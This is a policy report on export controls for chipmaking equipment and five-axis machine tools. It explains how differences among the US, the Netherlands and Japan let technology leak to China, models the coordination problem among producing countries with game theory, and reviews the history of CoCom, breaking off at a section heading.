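# Export Controls on Chipmaking Equipment and Machine Tools: How Gaps Between Producing Countries Leak Technology, and What Would Close Them

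## What equipment is at stake, who makes it, and how are exports controlled?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have a military use. This report covers two kinds of dual-use machine. Chipmaking equipment turns discs of silicon into computer chips, and computer-controlled machine tools cut metal into precise parts for anything from car engines to missiles. A few countries make the best of these machines. For chipmaking equipment, they are chiefly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and each decides for itself what its firms may sell. If one of them permits a sale that the others forbid, the technology reaches the buyer anyway. This is called leakage, and its possible extent depends first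 on whether the buyer can find a comparable machine elsewhere.

SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025, 15% more than in 2024.

### From silicon wafer to chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern factories. The factory, or "fab", builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time, often in dozens of layers. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, says turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. Most of those steps come from repeating one cycle.

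Deposition machines begin the cycle by laying a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer. The most precise can add a layer a single atom thick. A machine called a track then coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the photoresist, then moves the wafer slightly and does it again. The wafer returns to the track, which bakes it and develops the photoresist, leaving some parts of the film covered and others bare. Etching machines remove the bare parts, usually with reactive gases, and cleaning machines remove the debris and the leftover photoresist. For some layers, an ion implanter also shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. A polishing machine then flattens the surface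 for the next layer.

Throughout this process, inspection and measuring machines check the width of the lines, the alignment of each layer with the one below, and the presence of defects. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) counts them among the most valuable tools after lithography. This makes sense because an undetected fault in an early layer wastes all the work done on top of it.

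A fab needs all of these steps, so any of them can be a chokepoint. Without etching tools, for example, a fab with excellent lithography could print patterns in photoresist but not transfer them to the material underneath.

The industry sorts chips into generations called nodes, such as 28, 7 or 5 nanometres. The number is no longer the size of any particular part, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less power for each calculation.

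### Light, water and repeated exposure

How fine a pattern can a lithography machine print in one go? The answer follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by improving the printing process. Finer features need a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a smaller k₁.

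The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use an argon fluoride (ArF) laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. "Dry" models have air between the lens and the wafer, while immersion models have a thin layer of water there, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a laser makes this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs the light, so mirrors have to guide it instead of lenses. One EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Figures in the same paper imply a price of roughly $55 million to $80 million for an immersion machine.

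EUV light has a wavelength about fourteen times shorter than immersion DUV light, but the standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of only 0.33. With the same k₁, the formula therefore shows that EUV prints features only roughly three and a half times finer than immersion DUV. A fab can try to close that gap by exposing the same layer more than once.

Multiple patterning lets a fab make lines closer together than its machine can resolve in one exposure. The fab prints every second line, then uses another mask to print the lines in between. Some versions replace the extra exposures with extra rounds of deposition and etching, so a fab without EUV also relies more on the machines that do those steps. Every added step takes time and can introduce errors. If the second set of lines is a few nanometres out of place, the chip may be useless, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that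 work).

Fedasiuk and Torres, who write for the American Enterprise Institute and favour tighter controls, estimate that a Chinese fab spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV. The ratio is not higher because only the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures, out of more than 80 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Its 5-nanometre process looks considerably worse, with estimates they cite putting its costs 40 to 50% above TSMC's and its yields as low as 20%. Few commercial firms would choose to work this way, but one might if it could not buy EUV machines and its main customer wanted the chips regardless.

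Calling these machines "older" can be misleading. In 2021 Khan and colleagues put the limit of immersion lithography at 7 nanometres, and SMIC is now trying to go below that with the same class of tool.

### One supplier or several

Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the chipmaking equipment market, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ASML makes mostly lithography machines. Three of the others are American. Applied Materials has the broadest range, with products for most steps except lithography and tracks. Lam Research is strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition and leads in tracks. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with the same five companies at the top as the year before.

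For export controls, the position of each type of machine matters more than the ranking of the firms. The shares in the table come from Lin's guide *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses industry data from around 2021. The makers named elsewhere come mainly from Khan and colleagues, whose data are two years older.

| Machine | Leading country and share | Main makers there | Makers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
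| EUV lithography | Netherlands, 100% | ASML | None |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands, 91% | ASML | Nikon (Japan) |
| Dry ArF lithography | Netherlands, 57% | ASML | Nikon (Japan) |
| Tracks | Japan, 96% | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Less advanced models from Germany, South Korea and China |
| Plasma deposition | US, 91% | Applied Materials, Lam | ASM International (Netherlands), Piotech (China) |
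| Physical vapour deposition | US, 92% | Applied Materials, KLA | ULVAC (Japan), NAURA (China) |
| Rapid heat treatment | US, 90% | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco | Screen (Japan), AP Systems (South Korea) |
| Etching of conductors | US, 84% | Lam, Applied Materials | Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan), NAURA (China) |
| Etching of insulators | Japan, 60% | Tokyo Electron | Lam (US), AMEC (China) |
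| Wet etching and cleaning | Japan, 72% | Screen, Tokyo Electron | Lam (US), Semes (South Korea), NAURA (China) |

Only EUV machines have a single maker worldwide. For almost all the other equipment in the table, a rival firm operates under another government, usually an allied one. The same is true of inspection equipment, where KLA leads but Hitachi in Japan and ASML sell competing machines. These rivals make backfilling possible, meaning that a supplier in one country can make the sales that another country's controls forbid its own firms to make.

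A firm named in the last column does not always make an equal product. AMEC's etching machines were good enough for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre lines, but not for the finest features made on those lines. Chinese firms have also grown stronger since these figures. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that they made notable gains in polishing, dry etching, cleaning and deposition from 2019 to 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint.

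Immersion lithography nominally has two suppliers, ASML and Nikon, but Nikon, once a fierce competitor, sold no immersion machines in its 2026 fiscal year and only three dry ArF ones, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. Nikon wants that business back, and a ban on ASML alone would help it, because it already has the technology and lacks customers. Canon, the third established lithography firm, makes only older types of optical machines, which print coarser patterns. It also makes nanoimprint machines, which stamp the pattern onto the wafer with a template instead of projecting it with light. Khan and colleagues judged in 2021 that nanoimprint could match leading-edge resolution but left too many defects to compete in mass production. A Chinese competitor, Shanghai Aishengna, has now made the country's first immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's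 *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

Some component makers are harder to replace than the toolmakers they supply. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is ASML's only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML tells investors that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a prolonged period, it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Cymer, a Californian company that ASML has owned since 2013, makes light sources. Together with Gigaphoton of Japan and Coherent, it holds more than 80% of the market for ArF lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. Zeiss and Cymer therefore give Germany and the United States some influence over lithography, even though Germany makes none of the leading machines.

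Immersion machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and ASML often does this work on the customer's premises. With this maintenance the machines last a long time, and about 95% of those ASML sold in the past thirty years are still in use, some with their second or third owner. A government that blocks new sales but allows servicing therefore lets customers keep running the machines they already have.

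### Machine tools

A machine tool cuts, grinds or otherwise shapes metal, and a computer-controlled one follows a program instead of being guided by hand. The models that worry governments most have five axes. They move the cutter along three axes while rotating the cutter or the workpiece about two more, so the tool can follow a curved surface without stopping to reposition the part. Factories use these machines to make turbine blades for jet engines, but also quiet submarine propellers, missile parts and components for nuclear weapons. Control lists identify the sensitive models mainly by how many axes can move together and how precisely the machine returns to a given position.

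The machine tool market is much less concentrated than the lithography market, and no single country could deny a buyer a good five-axis machine. Japan has Mazak, Okuma and Makino, Germany has Hermle and Grob, and DMG Mori has large operations in both countries. Haas is American and DN Solutions is South Korean. Switzerland, Italy and Taiwan also have makers, and China builds large numbers of machines, most of them less precise. Fewer companies make the numerical controllers that steer the machines, and the leading ones include Fanuc of Japan and Siemens and Heidenhain of Germany. A lathe is also much easier to hide than a lithography machine, because it fits in a container, a trader can resell it, and thousands of ordinary workshops have a good reason to own one.

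### Why governments connect the machines with AI and weapons

Training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A country that cannot buy enough of them can try to make its own, but it needs chipmaking equipment to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American measures since 2018 have aimed to preserve the U.S. lead in advanced chips and in the computing and AI built on them. They also aim to frustrate China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial advances in chips and AI serve the armed forces.

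Machines matter more than chips for export controls because a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine may keep producing chips for decades. A current immersion scanner handles at least 275 wafers an hour, from which Fedasiuk and Torres calculate a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million wafer passes a year. Actual output will be lower because every machine has downtime, but one wrongly approved sale can still add to chip production for many years.

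The military case for controls covers older equipment than the AI case does, because missiles, radars and vehicles mostly do not need the latest chips. The House Select Committee describes military systems as critically reliant on chips of 45 nanometres and below, which includes many generations older than any an AI laboratory would want, and it would restrict the equipment for making those as well. But the same machines make chips for cars, household appliances and factory controls. A policy aimed at all weapons would therefore stop most of the equipment trade, while one aimed mainly at AI could ban a fairly short list of tools.

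### The vocabulary of export control

Export controls are based on control lists, which set out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. The lists define most items by technical thresholds, such as the wavelength of a scanner or the number of axes on a milling machine. Manufacturers can sometimes design a product to fall just short of a threshold and so stay off the list.

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter names the buyer, describes the goods and their purpose, and often attaches a signed promise from the end user. Officials then approve, refuse or set conditions. Some governments also claim authority over re-exports, when the first foreign buyer sends the goods on to another country. The United States also claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad.

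An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. It can cover an item that is on no control list if the exporter knows, or learns from the authorities, that the item will help make, for example, missiles or advanced chips. Its weakness is that somebody has to find out what happens inside a foreign factory, perhaps years after the sale.

An entity-based control requires a licence only for named companies or facilities. The best-known example is the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls. A countrywide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country.

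A separate licensing policy determines how often officials approve applications. The strictest common policy short of an outright ban is a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless there is a special reason to agree. By contrast, BIS applied a permissive policy to SMIC when it put the company on the Entity List in 2020, and the House Select Committee found that BIS went on to license equipment for it.

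ASML's NXT:1980i shows why the choice between these designs matters. This immersion machine suits a fab that makes 28-nanometre chips, but with repeated exposures it can also help make 7-nanometre ones. The American rules the committee examined restrict it only for fabs that make advanced logic chips, so a Chinese fab that declares 28-nanometre production can still buy it. The committee suspects that some of these machines end up on advanced production lines, but does not present this as a finding. A countrywide control with a presumption of denial would make the buyer's honesty matter much less, but ASML would also lose its sales to fabs that declare their production truthfully.

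## Why can one lenient government undo the controls of all the others?

If the Dutch government refused every Chinese order for the NXT:1980i, ASML would lose those sales, but Chinese fabs might still get immersion machines from Nikon if the Japanese government allowed it. No other government could undo a Dutch refusal to allow sales of EUV machines.

Two goods are substitutes if a buyer can use one in place of the other, as a fab could with ASML's and Nikon's immersion machines. They are complements if the buyer needs both, as with a lithography machine and the track that coats wafers for it. When producing countries sell substitutes, the most lenient government largely decides what the buyer gets. But a single strict government can stop a production line that needs a machine from each country.

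### One hundred machines from three countries

In a hypothetical example, a buyer wants 100 machines of one type each year. Firms in country A supply 40, firms in B another 40, and firms in C the last 20. All the machines are equally good. With enough orders, each country's firms could raise their output by half, to 60 machines in A, 60 in B and 30 in C.

Now A's government bans exports to this buyer. The buyer takes its cancelled orders to B and C, whose firms can deliver 90 machines between them. A has given up 40 sales to deny the buyer 10 machines, and its competitors have supplied the other 30. If B also bans exports, the buyer can still get 30 machines from C. It gets none only if C bans exports too.

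| Countries that ban exports | Machines delivered | Machines denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| A | 90 | 10 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| A and B | 30 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 100 |

If C alone bans sales, the ban achieves nothing because A and B can supply the machines instead. If A and B have already stopped selling, C's ban blocks 30 machines. An official in any of the three countries can therefore correctly argue that banning sales alone would mostly help foreign competitors. Officials in all three can make this argument at once, even though the countries could together block every machine.

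If B waits to join, it also has more sales to lose, because it sold 40 machines before A's ban and sells 60 after it.

Three months after the United States restricted chipmaking equipment on its own in October 2022, Bown (2023) warned in *The Return of Export Controls* that Dutch and Japanese firms could take over the business that American firms had to leave. The controls would then hurt American firms without protecting national security. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, report that toolmakers in third countries did use the American controls to win Chinese customers. Applied Materials helped to fund their study and had an obvious interest in that finding. The researchers also say that lost sales leave less money for research, so a country that bans alone may find its competitors' machines harder to beat a few years later.

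The export control policy that Congress adopted in 2018, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, describes unilateral controls as generally less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources". *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls unilateral controls futile if the buyer can easily get the technology from partner states.

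### When one line needs all three countries

Suppose instead that the three countries make different machines. A makes lithography machines, B etching machines and C inspection machines, and nobody else makes any of them. Each production line needs two machines from A, two from B and one from C. The buyer builds 20 lines a year, so it still buys 40, 40 and 20. The number of lines it can build is the smallest of three numbers:

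lines = min (A's machines / 2, B's machines / 2, C's machines)

If C, the smallest supplier, bans exports, it gives up 20 sales and the buyer can build no lines. A and B lose 80 sales between them without having banned anything, because their machines are useless to the buyer without C's. If A and B then announced bans too, nothing would change. C could instead set a partial limit, such as licensing 10 machines a year, which would hold the buyer to 10 lines.

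A lenient government can therefore impose its choice on strict ones when the products are substitutes, and the reverse is true when they are complements. In both cases, some country's firms lose money and its government does not get the policy it wanted.

A real fab combines the two. It needs every step, but for most steps it can choose between several makers. To stop a fab, governments only have to restrict all the makers of at least one machine it cannot do without. For EUV machines, this takes one government. For immersion machines, it takes the Dutch and the Japanese, at least until China's own immersion scanners are good enough. For conductor etching, China's NAURA would still sell machines even if the United States and Japan agreed on everything.

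"Cannot do without" is a hard condition to meet, however. Dallas (2024), in a policy paper for the Wilson Center, warns that chokepoints in chipmaking work only if they lie on a linear supply chain and if the final product is necessary for China's strategic aims. SMIC, for example, made 7-nanometre chips without the EUV machines that had looked necessary. Machines that do different jobs can turn out to be partial substitutes if the buyer is willing to pay for a worse process.

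### Weakest links and best shots

Keeping a machine out of a rival's hands is what economists call a public good for the countries that fear that rival. All of them benefit, whether or not they gave up any sales, so each would like the others to bear the cost. The textbook version of this problem adds up everyone's contributions, as with donations to a lighthouse. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many public goods do not add up like this. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, gives the formula for the weakest-link case:

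X = min xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the contribution of member i, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets. A sea wall is a typical example, since its lowest section determines how much water comes over. In the best-shot case, X = max xᵢ and only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

Export controls on substitutes, machines that can replace one another, are close to a weakest-link good, because a buyer refused by strict countries can buy from the most lenient one. Controls on complements, machines that a buyer needs together, are close to a best-shot good, because a single strict country can block the buyer by withholding its machine. The terms can be confusing, since "weakest link" suggests machines that depend on each other like links in a chain, and those are the complements.

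Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. Someone who skimps on a weakest-link good lowers the total for everyone, including themselves, and cannot rely on a more generous neighbour to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

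With controls on substitutes, a producing country has more reason to hold out than a member does in the standard weakest-link problem. That member saves only its own contribution, while a country that doesn't impose controls keeps its own sales and also picks up the sales that the others have given up, which is known as backfilling.

A lenient country does less damage if its capacity is limited. In the three-country example, C alone could supply only 30 of the 100 machines, so the bans by A and B still had some effect. Economists call this a weaker-link good, meaning that the lowest contribution matters most but does not alone determine the outcome. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design arrangements for such goods that leave members better off and that they will keep without outside enforcement. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*,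 Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. They found several possible equilibria, and even the best was inefficient. Governments are probably in a similar position, since each knows its own toolmakers' order books better than its allies do.

In the production-line example, where the ban is a best-shot good, A, B and C all lose their sales no matter which of them imposes it, so lost sales give none of them a reason to free ride by waiting for another to act. The threat of retaliation does give them a reason, because the buyer will direct it at the country that imposed the ban. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026) reports that Dutch officials worried about being the only EU country openly targeting China and pressed for an EU-wide approach.

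### When would two governments both ban?

Suppose only two countries, A and B, make the same machine. A ban costs a country 4 in lost sales. If only one of them bans sales, the other gains 3 by backfilling, the same proportion as the 30 machines out of 40 in the earlier example. If both ban sales, the buyer can't get the machine, and each country gets a security benefit worth v. A ban by one country alone brings no security benefit. The table compares each outcome with both countries continuing to sell.

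| | B bans | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| **A bans** | A gets v − 4, B gets v − 4 | A gets −4, B gets 3 |
| **A keeps selling** | A gets 3, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B keeps selling, A gets 0 by selling and −4 by banning, so A does better to sell. If B bans, A gets 3 by selling and v − 4 by banning, so A will ban only if v is above 7. Both countries prefer a joint ban to no ban if v is above 4. The outcome therefore depends on whether v is below 4, between 4 and 7, or above 7.

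If v is below 4, a joint ban would leave both countries worse off, so better monitoring or more trust would not help. Either v must rise or the cost in sales must fall. Evidence that the machines end up in weapons factories could raise v, and a shorter list of banned machines could lower the cost. Bown stresses persuasion and shared intelligence. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, wants the United States to offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies.

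A may have to pay B more than B would lose from a joint ban. Suppose that v is 12 for A but only 3 for B. A joint ban would make A better off by 8 and B worse off by 1. A payment of 1 would cover B's loss, but once A has stopped selling, B could gain 3 by backfilling. B therefore needs at least 4 to do as well by keeping its promise, which covers both its own loss and what it could have gained by taking A's sales. A would still come out 4 ahead after paying this.

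If v is between 4 and 7, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off with a joint ban, but each does better by selling, no matter what the other does, and a promise alone does not change that. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, see this problem in arrangements among arms suppliers. The suppliers share an interest in restricting supply, but each also has an interest in cheating if it can avoid detection.

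Repetition can help, because sales come up every year and a cheater may lose the agreement. Say that each country will go back to selling permanently if it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gains 3 until the other finds out and nothing afterwards, while an honest country gets v − 4 every year. Let δ be the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. If cheating comes to light after n years, honesty pays as long as

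δⁿ ≥ (7 − v) / 3

With v at 5 and discovery after one year, δ has to be at least 0.67, a modest requirement for a government. The minimum rises to 0.87 if discovery takes three years and 0.93 if it takes six. A six-year delay is plausible. According to Bown, Soviet buyers approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese machine-tool maker, in 1981, and the public learned of the resulting illegal sales in 1987.

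A prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for fast detection and a penalty that the other members will actually impose. Smith and Udis also mention a no-undercutting rule, under which members agree to refuse any sale that another member has refused. This makes cheating easier to define, but someone still has to detect it. Bown points out, however, that harsher penalties make allies less willing to add new products to the common list.

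If v is above 7, the dilemma disappears and an assurance problem takes its place. Each country wants to ban if the other does, and cheating does not pay. But a country that bans alone still loses 4, so doubt about the other is enough to prevent agreement. If A thinks that B will ban with probability p, A should ban when

p ≥ 4 / (v − 3)

A needs to be 80% sure of B when v is 8, but only 50% sure when v is 11. The remedy here is information rather than punishment. The two governments can agree on one list, start on the same day and show each other their licensing decisions. Martin (2009), writing about international institutions in general in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, makes the related argument that multilateral arrangements may suit coordination problems but are a poor solution where states have a continuing reason to defect.

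Doubts about whether others are complying also affect companies. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of today's controls with those of CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. The French sales may have been partly an excuse, but the company could not have used it if all the members had kept to the agreement.

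A country can also try to solve an assurance problem by going first. If A's ban is public and hard to reverse, a country B with v above 7 will follow in its own interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same move only gives B an extra 3. The United States went first in October 2022, and Rogowsky dates an informal understanding with Japan and the Netherlands to January 2023. Their agreement might mean that v was high in both countries, but Washington was also pressing them hard, so the sequence does not show which game they were playing. Nobody can look up v either, and a government that hopes for compensation has a reason to understate it.

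### How a country can join and still leak

The game treats a ban as all or nothing, but in practice a government can announce controls and leave much of the trade in place. In the earlier example, firms in C, the last of the three countries to join, can make 30 machines a year. C's control list leaves out some models that A and B restrict, so 6 of the 30 machines need no licence. C's officials approve a quarter of the applications for the other 24, which lets through 6 more. They refuse 18, but about 2 of those reach the buyer anyway through false paperwork or a trader abroad. The buyer still gets 14 machines a year from a country that has officially joined the ban. If C's controls also start six months after everyone else's, the buyer gets another 15 machines before they take effect.

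Technology can leak because one country has narrower rules, softer licensing, weaker enforcement or later start dates than the others. Each gap needs a different fix, so it matters which one is responsible for a leak.

Narrower rules are the easiest to find, because anyone can compare two published lists. Servicing is the clearest current case. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American rules forbid Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. Washington and The Hague still disagreed in June 2026 about selling and servicing less advanced equipment, according to Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The servicing case is a little puzzling, because a fab needs its American machines as well as its Dutch ones, so the American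 refusal alone should eventually halt production. These fabs are still producing, so they have presumably found other ways to maintain or replace the American machines.

Lenient licensing is harder to see than a difference in control lists, because two countries with identical lists can still reach opposite decisions on the same buyer, and outsiders rarely learn about individual decisions. Leniency can also spread. CoCom's members could ask for exceptions, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how these grew into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s, as Washington asked for more and other members did the same.

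Even when countries have the same rules and make the same licensing decisions, one may enforce them less strictly because it has fewer inspectors, less intelligence or milder courts. Some companies then sell illegally. Others sell lawfully to a permitted buyer who passes the goods on to a forbidden one, which is known as diversion. The punishment companies expect matters. Bown notes that after the Toshiba affair, a Japanese court fined the company just $15,000.

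Even a temporary delay in one country's controls can have lasting effects, because the machines delivered in the meantime can run for decades. ChinaTalk describes a pattern in which the United States tightened its rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. Buyers can use that time to stockpile, and Rogowsky lists stockpiling after early policy signals among the weaknesses of the American system itself.

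A law meant to end these differences can itself create a delay. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to adopt controls comparable to the American ones, so that Chinese companies could not buy from foreign suppliers what American firms may not sell. The Senate version allows 150 days for negotiations, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). At C's rate of 30 machines a year, 240 days would be enough for about 20 machines. In late November 2026 the bill's supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, while the Dutch foreign minister said openly that the Netherlands aimed to stop it.

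### Quality, switching and spare capacity

The three-country example assumes that all the machines are equally good, that the buyer can switch makers for free, and that every maker can expand by half. These assumptions are not based on data, and changing them can greatly change the result.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, offer a way to deal with imperfect substitutes. In their model, a group of countries cuts a target off from the goods that the group controls. The target's loss, measured as the fall in the logarithm of its output, is

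loss = β / (σ − 1) × log (1 / (1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to the goods it loses. σ measures how easily the target can replace one good with another, and β, a number between 0 and 1, describes how output grows with inputs. The formula applies when σ is above 1, meaning the goods are substitutes. When σ is 1 or less, they are complements, and losing any one of them stops production.

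The model describes a whole economy, but it can be applied loosely to a single type of machine. With β close to 1 and σ at 2, a coalition that controls 85% of supply cuts the target's output to about 15% of its former level, and one that controls 95% cuts it to about 5%. If the machines are much closer substitutes, with σ at 5, the target can do far more with the remaining supply, and it keeps about 62% of its output in the first case and 47% in the second.

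The loss also rises faster as Ω approaches 1. Raising Ω from 85% to 95% adds nearly five times as much to the loss as raising it from 50% to 60%. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) concludes that a rival supplier does most of its damage to a dominant country's power while growing from 1% to 10% of the market. By this reasoning, Japan's share of the immersion market, about 9% around 2021, matters much more to a joint ban than its size suggests.

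But this comparison calls for caution, because the target in the model is too small to affect world prices and so can buy as much as it can afford from the remaining suppliers. Nikon, with no recent immersion sales, could not quickly replace ASML, however much Chinese fabs were willing to pay.

Switching makers would probably also cause some disruption, because a fab adjusts its process to the machines it has. A different maker's machine would require new tests and probably lower yields for a while. If the buyer therefore accepted only half of the 30 replacement machines in the first year, A's ban would leave it with 75 machines instead of 90.

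The effect of A's ban may depend most on how much spare capacity B and C have. If they can expand by only a tenth, the ban leaves the buyer with 66 machines. If they can expand by two-thirds, the buyer still gets all 100. Toolmakers in B and C have a strong reason to build new plants if they expect the ban to last, so a ban that denies the buyer 34 machines in its first year may deny it none a few years later.

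## What did the Cold War export committee and its successor achieve?

Western governments have twice set up a body to keep firms in one country from undercutting another country's export controls. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and still exists. Both drew up common lists of restricted goods, but only CoCom let one member veto another's sale. China bought much of its first modern chipmaking equipment after that veto ended.

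### How CoCom worked

CoCom started work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the mid-1980s it had fifteen members: Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland and Spain. No treaty bound them. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement, a political promise without legal force. The members kept its workings secret, partly to avoid opposition at home. About a dozen permanent staff ran it on roughly $500,000 a year, and for a long time they copied their reports on a hand-cranked machine.

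CoCom's members agreed on three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods. CoCom never published the lists, but an exporter could work out most of their contents from the members' national lists.

Every decision needed unanimity, which made controls harder to adopt but also harder to waive. Any one government could keep a machine off the list. Once a machine was listed, a government that wanted to let a firm sell it to Moscow had to request an exception, which any other member could refuse. The members had eighteen days to decide, plus another two weeks if they could not agree. For the less sensitive goods, about half of the dual-use list, each government decided for itself.

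The veto over exceptions let members block backfilling, because a government that hoped to pick up its allies' lost sales had to ask those allies first. The allies would also learn of the proposed sale before it happened, which reassured members who were willing to hold back as long as the others did.

CoCom could not force a member government to ask its permission for an export. It had no inspectors or penalties, and it left enforcement to each member's customs service and police, though a subcommittee compared national methods. Members used a paper trail to guard against diversion. The importing country's government certified the order and later confirmed that the goods had arrived, and the importer promised not to re-export them without permission. These checks did little about Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were outside CoCom. According to Wrubel, Soviet buyers obtained listed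 goods through these countries and also bought some comparable products made there.

A 1976 case shows how a company whose government followed CoCom's rules could lose a sale when another member did not. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, but changed its mind on learning that similar ones were available from France. It then asked CoCom for approval, as the rules required. Investigators found that French firms had already exported such presses to the Soviet Union without anyone seeking CoCom's approval. France never admitted this, so CoCom refused the American request and Cyril Bath lost the order.

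### Why members cooperated, and when they stopped

The members had a common military reason for the controls. The Soviet bloc had more soldiers and weapons, and in the early 1950s NATO decided to make up for this with better technology, which its planners called a "force multiplier". This lead would be of little use if the Soviet bloc could buy the same technology, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes export controls as an inevitable result of NATO's decision.

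CoCom's members agreed on the threat but disagreed about how much trade to restrict. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a standard history of CoCom, distinguishes economic warfare, which tries to weaken the target's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of military value. The United States often wanted economic warfare, while its allies usually wanted a strategic embargo. The allies accepted a very broad embargo during the Korean War, when a Soviet attack on Western Europe seemed possible, but insisted on cutting the lists of restricted goods in 1954, after the fighting stopped.

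Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could also end aid to any country that allowed strategic exports to the communist states. This threat alone doesn't explain the allies' cooperation well, because in Mastanduno's history they got their shorter lists in 1954, while the act was still in force. Mastanduno puts more weight on American leadership, which worked best when Washington kept to a list that its allies found reasonable and applied it strictly to its own firms. In the 1970s it did neither very well, and its own requests for exceptions encouraged the others to make more.

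Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) compares CoCom with many other cases in which one country wanted others to join its economic sanctions. Others joined more readily when the leading country accepted substantial costs itself and worked through an international institution. Martin attributes this to credibility, because a government that has visibly given up sales is less likely to resume them and undercut its partners. There may be another reason, since a government probably accepts high costs mostly for causes that its allies also care about. Still, Mastanduno's history of the 1970s is consistent with Martin's comparison, since it shows that allies watched what Washington did with its own exports.

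The United States also took a long time to review other members' exception requests, and some of them suspected it did so to give American firms a commercial advantage. It was the only member that claimed authority over re-exports from other countries, which European critics called technological imperialism. Its own control list went well beyond the common one. Wrubel reports that in the late 1980s only 124 of the 214 numbered categories on the American list matched CoCom's.

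### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

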